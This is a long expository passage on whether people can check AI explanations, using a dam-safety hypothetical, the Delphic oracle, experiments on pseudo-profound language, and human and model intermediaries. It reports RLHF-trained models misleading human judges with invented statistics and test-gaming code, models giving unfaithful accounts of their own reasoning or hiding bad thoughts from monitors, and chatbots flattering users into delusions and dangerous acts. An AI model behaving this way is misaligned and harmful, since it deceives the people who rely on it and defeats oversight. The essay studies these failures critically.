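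Training the models made people more likely to approve their work but hardly improved the work itself. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about passages before the models were trained and 65.1% afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When the researchers repeated the passage experiment with a reward based on the general preferences of chatbot users, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

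The judges spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained than before, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests, because its reward came from passing the two easiest. One of its programs passed every test that the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's program was also harder to read, so the judge had to depend on the tests they had written. The model that answered questions learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and to stop contradicting itself halfway through.

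A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the arguments was never given the passages, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right, and the model could learn only to sound convincing.

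The critics reran one of the experiments with a newer model and full passages, and training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened passages, its accuracy barely rose above chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, which had happened in the original experiment. The critics didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they looked less closely at the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

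*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the scoring program because real people don't have time to check long documents either.

Real people accepted many more wrong answers once a model had learned to argue for them, and the software faults don't change that. The critics are right, though, that the experiment shows little about how ordinary training affects a model, because developers would normally give the model the document they were asking about. The reply's point about systems that know more than their judges is also reasonable. If engineers rated the dam system's explanations without seeing the gauge readings, they would approve of an invented reading for gauge 17 as much as a real one. The developer should let those engineers see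 the readings and give them enough time to check them.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

Explanations can make overreliance worse even when nobody has trained the model to persuade. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. When the AI explained its suggestions, people were more likely to accept them, right or wrong.

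Other experiments had better results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong exit if the AI also showed its route. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but following a marked route is fairly quick. In easy mazes, the route made little difference because people could solve those themselves.

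Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that the results are mixed because an explanation improves people's decisions only if it helps them check the answer. A list of the words that led an AI to call a review positive doesn't do this, because the reader still has to read the review and decide.

People who use chatbots seem to respond in the same way. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The effect of contradictions is worrying because the model that Wen and colleagues studied had learned to stop contradicting itself.

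The dam system's message would probably do well by this standard. Operators who read "Water pressure under the left end of the dam has risen for nine days although the lake has not" can check it in ten minutes by comparing the pressure and lake-level records. "A comprehensive assessment of foundation behaviour indicates elevated risk" would also sound like a reason, but the operators would have nothing to look up. They would be wise to give it no more weight than the bare instruction.

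### A correct explanation of the wrong process

An explanation can be legible, checkable and correct, and still not describe how the model found its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum at around 92, while another worked out that it must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

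When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Claude hadn't used this method, which is the one schools teach, and had presumably learned to describe it from people's explanations of their own sums. Anyone can still use the method to confirm that the answer is 95.

This matters to someone who wants to know when Claude will go wrong, though not to someone who only wants the sum. A person who uses the school method might forget to carry the 1 and get 85. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit could also get 85, but it could get 105 if its estimate was too high, and reminding it to carry wouldn't help. Similarly, the operators could confirm the dam system's argument from gauges 14 and 17 and act on it safely this week. But if the system had actually noticed something else, such as the colour of the water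 on a camera, they would be wrong to assume it would still warn them next year if the camera was broken.

Researchers have begun to train models to describe their own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Other researchers had already used automated tools to label many patterns in the model's internal numbers with the kind of text that activates them. For example, a pattern that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris might be labelled "city names". Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to reply with the label when a pattern was fed into it as if it were a word.

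The copy could then describe patterns it had never seen, and its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the labels. Reusing the label of the most similar known pattern scored 58.5, and asking the model without training it scored 40.1. Llama-3.1-70B, a model nearly nine times as large, scored 63.9 on the smaller model's patterns, or 74.1 after the researchers taught it how the two models' internal numbers corresponded. But two close relatives of the small model did as well as the copy, so the advantage may come from having similar internal numbers rather than from being the same model.

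These scores measure agreement with labels that automated tools produced, so the copy would also learn the tools' mistakes. The researchers also tried a kind of question that is easier to test. They gave a model a problem with a hint in it, such as "Hint: B", and trained it to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Here too, models explained themselves better than other models could explain them. Claude and DeepSeek usually failed to admit this kind of influence when the hint was the Stanford professor's favourite answer.

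The operators could similarly ask the dam system whether it would still tell them to open the gates if last month's inspector hadn't mentioned seepage. They could then delete the inspector's note, run the system again, and see whether it had predicted its own advice correctly. A developer could repeat this test thousands of times and publish how often the system's predictions were correct.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the advice based on it will work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models do two kinds of technical work and explain their decisions. When the models tuned a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer chip, they could see little of what happened inside the chip. Their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points.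 When they adjusted how other AI models learned, they could see more, and their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent for both kinds of work.

Two kinds of task are too few to establish a general pattern, but the distinction is useful at the dam. The operators can read gauge 17 to confirm that pressure is rising, but they can't confirm that lowering the lake by three metres will reduce it. The system could help by predicting how much the pressure should fall once the lake is down one metre. If the operators start on Wednesday, they will know by Thursday whether the prediction was right.

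### How grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All these explanations use ideas that people already have. A system that has developed a new idea might have to teach it to people before they could check an argument that depends on it. Researchers have tried this in chess, where the best programs have long been stronger than any human.

Some evidence suggests that chess programs use ideas that people lack. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In its deeper layers, which do more to make it a strong player, accuracy dropped to 50–65%.

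AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never studied a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in it that would be new to grandmasters. They didn't know in advance what those ideas would be, so they couldn't search for specific ones.

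They started from the fact that AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before it chooses one. At each step of a sequence, its network holds a list of internal numbers, z. The researchers compared the sequence AlphaZero chose with ones it had rejected, and looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the chosen sequence the higher score at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

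The product v · z multiplies each internal number by its weight and adds up the results. Keeping the weights small in total leaves most of them at zero, so v picks out one idea instead of a mixture. If v measures how active a player's pieces are, the chosen plan makes them more active than the rejected plans do. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

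Many of the ideas would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They showed example positions for each idea to another AI that didn't know it, and kept the idea only if that AI then played such positions better. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, and kept only ideas that relied on patterns missing from the human games.

The ideas that survived are hard to put into words. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it seems to give Black time to recover. The researchers roughly describe the idea as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but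 admit that any label oversimplifies it.

Researchers used puzzles to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters, whom the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated an idea, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lessons than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

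The study included only four grandmasters and had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Part of their improvement may have come from learning that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Any improvement is still notable, because they were among the best players in the world and had little left to learn from ordinary lessons.

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that it is hard to judge how complete the chess grandmasters' understanding was. It also notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to explain their methods to one another, which the grandmasters didn't have to do. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand, but he hopes that other tools, perhaps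 also AI, could break those solutions into manageable parts.

### Explanations that didn't teach

It would be much easier if an AI could simply write down what it had learned. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether written explanations could teach people a strategy for finding faults. Suppose a pipe has eight sections and one of them is blocked. A pressure reading in the middle rules out four sections, whatever it shows. A reading after the first section will usually rule out only one. The information each reading gives, in bits, is

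−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the possible faults on one side of the reading. The middle reading gives 1 bit and the reading after the first section gives about 0.54, so it is best to start in the middle.

A program learned this strategy from examples of electrical circuits, and language models turned its rules into plain English. Some participants learned from these explanations, some from short explanations written by experts, and some from examples alone. They all then chose tests in 15 problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists, which have the same underlying structure.

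Other language models judged the AI-written explanations better than the templates that experts had written for earlier studies, even though those templates had successfully taught people. But participants who read the AI's explanations did no better than those who had only examples. The experts' short explanations did help, but mainly participants who started with higher scores.

Length may be part of the reason. Earlier research by some of the same people had found that an explanation can do harm if understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem. The AI judges gave higher scores for depth and detail. They also gave high scores to some explanations that didn't account for the circuit's layout, and the researchers had to remove these before the experiment. Newer models may well write better lessons, but developers should test whether a lesson works on people instead of asking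 another model.

The dam's owner could use this approach with the unfamiliar pattern of readings that the system found on 22 earlier occasions. An engineer would look at the readings from one occasion, decide whether the foundation was leaking, and then open the inspection report. The foundation was leaking in 19 of the 22 cases, so an engineer could be right most of the time by always answering "leaking". The owner should therefore include readings from days with other patterns, and keep some cases back for a final test.

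In chess, the answer to such a puzzle is AlphaZero's move, and the grandmasters had good reason to accept it because AlphaZero was the stronger player. The engineer can check the dam system's claims against the reports of inspectors who dug into the foundation and wrote down what they found. If the system had learned a false pattern, the engineer would see that in the reports too. An engineer can't check a riddle such as "give the river its due" against an inspection report, so one who thought it meant the irrigation release could keep thinking so until it rained on Saturday.

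## Riddles and ambiguous answers

When the dam system tells the operators to "give the river its due", they have to work out what it means. If they act on the wrong reading and the dam fails, people will say the operators misread the warning. If the system had written "open the irrigation release" and that had been wrong, the error would have been the system's, and anyone could have found it in the log.

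The most famous speaker of this kind was the oracle at Delphi. For about a thousand years, Greeks and their neighbours took questions there, and a priestess called the Pythia answered on behalf of the god Apollo.

### Croesus and the great empire

The historian Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, tells how Croesus, the king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, tested seven oracles before consulting Delphi about the Persians. His messengers asked each one, on the hundredth day after they set out, what the king was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze pot, which he thought nobody would guess. The Pythia at Delphi described the smell of tortoise and lamb cooking in bronze.

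Croesus sent Delphi a fortune in gold and asked whether he should attack Persia. The Pythia answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, fought one indecisive battle and went home. The Persian king, Cyrus, followed him and captured his capital, so the empire Croesus destroyed was his own. The Pythia had also told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. The mule was Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father of lower rank.

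After his defeat, Croesus sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether Apollo made a habit of deceiving his benefactors. The Pythia replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant, and that he had only himself to blame. In Herodotus's story, Croesus accepts this, which was too generous of him. A second question would have been sensible, but it would have helped only if the Pythia had answered plainly, and the warning about the mule suggests she might not have.

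The tortoise gave Croesus a good reason to trust the oracle, but not his own reading of it. If he was certain that Delphi spoke the truth, but the sentence was equally likely to mean either empire, he could infer only a 50% chance of victory from it. Similarly, the dam system's ten-year record is a reason to trust its advice, but not the operators' interpretation of that advice. If they are 99% sure that the system is right and 60% sure that it means the spillway gates, they should be only about 59% sure that opening the gates is the right advice.

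### How often Delphi spoke in riddles

Most of Delphi's real answers were probably much duller. In *The Delphic Oracle* (1978), the classicist Joseph Fontenrose catalogued the surviving responses and classed 75 of them as Historical, meaning that the Pythia gave them during the lifetime of the earliest writer to report them. Lisa Raphals later put much of the catalogue into a spreadsheet, which labels 48 of the 75 as answers to questions about worship, such as whether to found a festival or which god to honour. In the 350s BC, for example, the Athenians asked about letting out sacred land near Eleusis.

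Fontenrose found that these answers were ordinary instructions and statements. In a 1979 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he added that no verifiable response from any oracle resembled the ones in Herodotus. At Dodona, an oracle the Greeks respected just as much, people received a yes, a no or the name of a god, often by lot.

Peter Green, Fontenrose's opponent in the exchange, thought the argument was circular. Few contemporary records survive from 750 to 450 BC, when Delphi was most influential, so accepting only contemporary records excludes nearly everything about the oracle in that period. Green agreed that most answers were routine but saw no reason to dismiss the exceptions as inventions. Fontenrose accused Green of circular reasoning too. Green had used Herodotus's stories to infer that Delphi lost its nerve after some bad predictions about Persia, and had then used that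 loss of nerve to support the stories.

Green is right about the gap in the records, but a gap doesn't show that the Pythia spoke in riddles during that period. From about 430 BC onwards, there is good evidence that she gave plain answers. Storytellers also had a reason to prefer riddles, since a warning about a mule becoming king of the Medes is much more entertaining than an instruction to sacrifice to Zeus. This matters for anyone who wants an AI to speak like an oracle, because the real oracle may have kept its standing for centuries mainly by answering questions directly.

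Even a plain answer could be hard to prove wrong. According to Thucydides, when the Spartans asked in 431 BC whether to go to war with Athens, Apollo told them that they would win if they fought with all their strength. They did win, but if they had lost, they could have concluded that they hadn't tried hard enough.

### When riddles became suspicious

Plutarch, a priest at Delphi around AD 100, wrote a dialogue about why the Pythia no longer answered in verse. Its main speaker, Theon, explains that people once put everything into verse, even history and philosophy, and that the oracle switched to prose when they did.

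The audience's attitude to obscurity had also changed. Theon says that people once revered strange and roundabout language as a sign of divine power. Later they wanted answers they could easily understand, and they began to suspect that riddles and double meanings helped prophets cover up their mistakes. *Oracular Ambiguity as a Mediation Triple* (Kindt, 2008) refers to this passage and to a similar joke by the satirist Lucian, in which a minor god complains to Apollo that his oracles are so unclear that "your hearers need another Apollo to interpret them".

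Theon does defend the old riddles. Kings, tyrants and powerful cities used to consult Delphi on matters very important to them, and an unwelcome answer in plain words could have endangered the god's servants. Verse softened the answer and kept it from enemies. By Plutarch's time, most people were asking whether to marry, make a voyage or lend money, so nobody needed protection.

Plutarch was defending the institution he worked for, and if Fontenrose is right, some of the riddles he was explaining never came from Delphi. But his account that obscurity impressed people until they asked what purpose it served is believable, because it doesn't flatter the oracle. An AI that spoke in riddles might lose its audience much sooner, because its users could ask another model the same question and get a plain answer.

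### Why an ambiguous source keeps its reputation

Probability theory supports the suspicion that Plutarch describes. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a source has real foresight and that it is guessing. The source makes a sharp prediction, which a real seer would get right 90% of the time and a guesser 10% of the time. If the prediction comes true, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the source has foresight:

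(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The listener's belief rises from 50% to 90%. If the prediction fails, it falls to 10%. Now suppose the source says something that would fit any outcome. A seer and a guesser are both certain to be "right":

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The listener has learned nothing, however impressive the fulfilment looks.

Ambiguity suits a guesser. Suppose a listener starts out 50% sure that the speaker is a real seer. Three sharp predictions from a guesser would probably all fail and lower that belief to about 0.1%, while three ambiguous ones would leave it at 50%. A real seer has reason to be sharp, because three sharp predictions would probably all come true and raise the belief to 99.9%.

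A speaker's choice to be ambiguous is evidence that they are guessing. If guessers choose riddles 80% of the time and seers choose them 20% of the time, a listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the speaker was a seer should lower it to 20% on hearing a riddle, even before events test the prediction. This evidence is weaker if a seer would have a good reason to be obscure, such as danger from a tyrant.

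Real riddles seldom fit every outcome. The prophecy about a great empire would have been false if the war had ended in a draw, as its first battle did. Kindt argues that Delphic answers allowed at most a very small number of readings. If so, an answer that comes true is some evidence of foresight. Suppose a riddle fits three of ten equally likely outcomes. A guesser would be right 30% of the time, so a fulfilled riddle should raise belief in the speaker's foresight from 50% to about 75%.

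But some of the stories Kindt retells suggest that people accepted far more than three. King Cleomenes of Sparta received a prophecy that he would take Argos. He set fire to a sacred grove, learned that it belonged to a hero called Argos, and realised that he had already fulfilled the prophecy. The Pythia warned the emperor Nero to beware of the seventy-third year. Nero was about 30 and wasn't worried, but he soon lost his throne to Galba, who was 73.

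Kindt is surely right that fulfilments like these are too far-fetched for anyone at Delphi to have planned, but that doesn't make the oracle more credible. If burning a grove can count as capturing a city, many other events could have counted too. The calculation depends on how many outcomes people would have accepted as fulfilments, and nobody listed those beforehand.

The dam operators could make such a list on Tuesday by writing down what they think the riddle predicts and which gauge readings would prove it wrong. That would give them a precise prediction, but it would be their own, not the system's. If it failed, the system's defenders could say that the operators had misunderstood the riddle. The ambiguity also makes the system hard to correct, because its developer can't train it to avoid an error that nobody can show it made.

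### Does obscurity impress people?

People may admire a riddle even though it has given them no evidence. Dan Sperber's *The Guru Effect* (2010) describes how readers often judge a text profound because they have failed to understand it. If they trust the author, they assume the text is worth the effort and take its difficulty as a sign that the thought is too deep for simple words. They also notice that other people admire the author, so the admiration can grow without anyone having understood much.

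Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how people respond to impressive-sounding nonsense. They used websites that combine fashionable spiritual words at random into sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In the first study, 279 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), with 3 meaning "fairly profound". The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average above 3. In a later study with 114 people, random sentences and vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra together averaged 2.72, compared with 3.05 for well-known motivational sayings and 1.44 for dull truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

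These ratings probably make people look more gullible than they are. Four of the five points on the scale meant at least "somewhat profound". The instructions also asked participants to think about what each statement might mean, which implied that it meant something. Participants could also call a sentence profound without committing to act on it.

The lack of consequences may matter a lot. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people accept a statement at first and need further effort to doubt it. They cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who found that distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true. One of his experiments used statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star". But Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, had already objected that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other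 researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", this automatic acceptance disappeared. The dam operators have a strong reason to care what the riddle means, so they would probably be harder to impress than a student filling in a questionnaire.

Pennycook and colleagues gave no author for their sentences. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the author matters. It showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of nonsense, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual leader. The scientist, an invented particle physicist called Edward K. Leal, appeared with a chalkboard full of equations, and the spiritual leader, Saul J. Adrian, appeared with a purple galaxy (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *Bullshit is deemed more credible if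 attributed to a scientist*).

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible on average than the spiritual leader's, and the scientist's average was higher in every country. 76% of participants rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint, compared with 55% for the spiritual leader's. But the median rating was the midpoint, and Hoogeveen and colleagues think many people may have chosen it because they couldn't judge. The experiment shows that authority makes nonsense more credible, but because it didn't include a scientist who said something clear, it doesn't show whether talking nonsense makes an authority more impressive.

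Experiments in Oppenheimer (2005), *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that needlessly difficult writing makes authors look worse. In a survey from the same paper, 86.4% of 110 Stanford students admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then took passages from graduate school applications and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. He asked 71 students whether they would admit the applicant and how sure they were, and combined the answers into a score from −7 to 7. The original passages averaged 0.67, versions with a third of these words replaced averaged −0.17, and versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

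Using a thesaurus can make prose clumsy, so Oppenheimer also tried simplifying a text. When he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, readers' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. In *Good writing style* (2005), a news report about the research, he explained that the problem is using long words needlessly.

One of his experiments tested difficulty and authority together. Thirty-nine students read a paragraph by the philosopher René Descartes in either a simpler or a harder translation. Half of them knew that it was by Descartes, and the others thought the author was anonymous. They rated the author's intelligence out of 7:

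| | Simpler translation | Harder translation |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The author's reputation had the largest effect. Descartes's name added at least 1.6 points, while the harder translation took away at most 0.9, so Descartes in a difficult translation still seemed cleverer than an unknown author in a clear one. A famous speaker can be somewhat obscure and still seem clever, but Descartes did best in the clear translation. The groups had only about ten students each, so even if difficulty hurt famous authors less than unknown ones, the experiment could easily have missed the difference.

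The guru effect may also depend on readers blaming the difficulty on something other than bad writing, as Oppenheimer's last experiment hints. When a text was hard to read for an obvious outside reason, such as a printer low on toner, readers overcorrected and judged the author more intelligent. People who can't follow an AI they believe is far cleverer than they are may likewise blame their own limits and think more of the AI. None of these experiments tested that, but it fits Sperber's account. The harder Descartes translation was also still understandable, and the effect Sperber describes may be strongest when readers can't find a definite claim to judge.

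An AI would therefore gain little by starting with riddles. Operators would probably think a new system that spoke like the one at the dam was broken. They might accept riddles from a system with ten years of correct forecasts, at least until somebody asked it to say the same thing plainly.

### Chatbots that spoke like prophets

In 2025, reporters documented chatbots that had shifted from useful answers to mystical ones. In May, Miles Klee wrote in *Rolling Stone* about people whose partners believed ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. It called one man a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker". He wept as he read the messages aloud to his partner, who saw only spiritual jargon in them. He told her he was growing so quickly that they might soon be incompatible.

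In June, Kashmir Hill described a more dangerous case in *The New York Times*. A Manhattan accountant who had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. It told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them from within. On its advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine and withdrew from his friends and family. He asked whether he could fly if he jumped from a nineteen-storey building and believed completely that he could. ChatGPT replied that he would not fall if he believed it "architecturally".

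Nobody can say what it means to believe something "architecturally", so if he had jumped, anyone still loyal to the chatbot could have said that he had believed in the wrong way, just as Croesus had misunderstood which great empire would fall. Instead, he grew suspicious and accused ChatGPT of lying. It answered that it had manipulated him and "wrapped control in poetry". That confession deserves no more trust than the prophecy. ChatGPT also said that it had done the same to twelve other people, a story as dramatic as the one about the Breakers.

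Hill also wrote about a mother of two who asked ChatGPT to put her in touch with a higher plane, as a Ouija board is supposed to. ChatGPT told her that "guardians" were responding. She came to regard one of them, Kael, as her true partner. After a fight with her husband about this, the police charged her with domestic assault.

The accountant's story resembles that of Croesus in another way. The accountant had come to trust ChatGPT on spreadsheets, where he could see whether the answers worked, and he extended that trust to claims he could not check. Prior authority, the main factor in the experiments, can come from ordinary competence, so a system that is excellent at most things would have a great deal of it.

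These cases can't show how common the problem was, because reporters look for people who were harmed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. But many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't count mystical language. The reports do show that such language can accompany serious harm, including in a man who, by his own and his mother's account, had no history of illness that would explain a break with reality.

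ChatGPT didn't need hidden knowledge to talk this way, so the strangeness of such messages is a poor reason to look for a secret in them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users who like being called starchildren presumably give those messages a thumbs-up. Models can also drift into mysticism when there is no user to please. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other, they typically moved from philosophy to gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in silence.

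### Secrets and exercises

An AI could have a legitimate reason to be obscure if a plain answer would be dangerous. Plutarch's priests had to worry about tyrants, and the dam system might have to mention something a saboteur could use.

Riddles protect secrets badly, however. Suppose an inspection hatch has a four-digit code, and the system reminds the crew of it by writing "the year the church went under". A local engineer remembers that this was 1931. A saboteur who finds twenty floods in a history book about the valley has to try at most twenty codes instead of 10,000. The saboteur can also keep guessing until the hatch opens. The operators can't keep guessing what the river's due means, because a wrong guess could use up the time they have until Friday.

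The system could instead say that it is withholding something: "I have left out the hatch code. The chief engineer can give it to you." The operators would then know what was missing and whom to ask, and could read the rest of the message literally. Someone with clearance could also review whether the secrecy was justified. If the system hides things in riddles, a reviewer can't easily tell a sensible precaution from an attempt to avoid blame. Anthropic's constitution similarly lets Claude decline to answer but tells it not to be deliberately vague.

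Security researchers often work this way. They announce that a program has a serious flaw and which versions it affects, but hold back the method of attack until users have had time to install a fix. Even that much shows attackers where to look. When revealing that a weakness exists would be dangerous, the system should tell the chief engineer privately and leave it out of the general message. A riddle sent to everyone would give the saboteur a hint, and the crew still might not understand it.

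Riddles could also make people think for themselves. The best example again comes from Herodotus. In 480 BC, with a Persian army approaching, the Pythia told the Athenians plainly to flee. They asked again, and she said that only a wooden wall would survive, and that "divine Salamis", an island near Athens, would destroy women's sons. Some older men thought the wall was an old thorn fence around the Acropolis, the city's citadel. Others thought it was the fleet. The official interpreters took the line about Salamis as a warning against fighting at sea. The politician Themistocles argued that the god would have said "cruel Salamis" if Athenians were going to die there. The Athenians took his advice, and the fleet won.

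If the story is true, the riddle started a useful public argument. But Themistocles had persuaded the city to build the ships a few years earlier, and he had good reasons to use them that didn't depend on the riddle's wording. The riddle also led a few Athenians to stay on the Acropolis behind a barricade of planks, where the Persians killed them.

A plain answer can provoke just as much thought. Chaerephon asked the Pythia whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and she said that no one was. Fontenrose counted this response as Historical. In Plato's account, the answer puzzled Socrates because he doubted it. It was definite enough for him to try to prove it wrong, so he questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen in the hope of finding someone wiser. He decided that he was wiser only in knowing how little he knew.

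Teachers do use puzzles, but the ones in the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero came with answers. An AI can also ask people to think without hiding anything from them. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people slow down, such as having them decide before seeing an AI's suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, though participants tended to dislike the ones that helped most. On Tuesday, the dam system could show the engineers the readings from gauges 14 and 17, ask them to write down what they thought was happening, and then give its own assessment, but it should skip this exercise at eleven o'clock on Friday.

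## Human and machine intermediaries

In 480 BC, the Athenians could overrule their official interpreters because they knew the oracle's words and could argue about them. The dam operators can't do that if they never see the system's message and only hear from a consulting engineer or a second AI model that the system "favours lowering the lake before the weekend".

### Four kinds of intermediary

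A spokesperson relays a message without adding anything. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo couldn't physically place its stones, so Aja Huang, one of its programmers, sat opposite Lee and put them where a screen showed him. Huang was a strong amateur player, but his opinion of the moves made no difference. If he had put a stone on the wrong point, anyone could have seen that the board didn't match the screen.

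An expert interpreter adds a judgement about what the message means. Rome's Sibylline Books were Greek verses that the Romans attributed to a prophetess, the Sibyl. An official board, which grew over time from two members to fifteen, kept the Books, and hardly anyone else could read them. In Roman tradition, King Tarquin had one early keeper sewn into a sack and thrown into the sea for letting a man copy from them. After a plague, a defeat or a strange omen, the Senate could order the board to consult the Books and report which rites would regain the gods' favour. Visitors to Delphi could take an answer home and argue about it, but the senators usually had only the board's report.

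A model can also translate or summarise what another model writes. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. The company said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning without training it to look good to users, and it also cited competitive advantage. Anthropic took a similar approach with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, using a smaller model to condense the longest chains of thought, about 5% of them, and showing users the rest in full.

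OpenAI's wish to leave the raw text alone is sensible, because its own experiment showed that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. But a user who reads the summary is two steps from the process that produced the answer. The chain of thought may leave out the Stanford professor's hint, and the summary may leave out part of the chain of thought.

A checker certifies a claim without explaining it. For example, British assay offices test silver spoons and stamp the ones that pass. A buyer who sees the sterling stamp can trust that the metal is at least 92.5% silver but learns nothing about how the smith made the spoon. Similarly, the proof assistant Lean can certify that a mathematical proof is correct without explaining it.

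One intermediary can do several of these jobs at once. In her report to the dam operators, the engineer relayed a concern about seepage, changed "must" to "favours", and certified the result with "We have reviewed the analysis and agree." The report would have been more useful if she had quoted the system's sentences, put her reading of them underneath, and listed what she had checked.

### How much gets through

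Suppose the engineer passes on 90% of the system's claims intact, and a model that summarises her report does the same with what it receives. If both lose claims at random, the share that reaches the operators intact is

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81%. A third link of the same quality would leave about 73%. Operators often need the whole message, though. The reasoned version of Tuesday's message contains about ten separate claims, and the chance that all ten survive two such links is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%.

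An engineer relaying an AI's claims is most likely to drop or soften the ones that strike her as odd, but those are the main reason to consult a system that notices things engineers don't. Models can distort claims too. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals and found that models often turned a cautious result about one group of patients into a general claim. Where human experts had also summarised the texts, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

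Intermediaries in a chain add to each other's losses, but two who work side by side can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose two people separately interpret a message that must mean either yes or no, and each is right 90% of the time. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, and they disagree over the other 18%. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988

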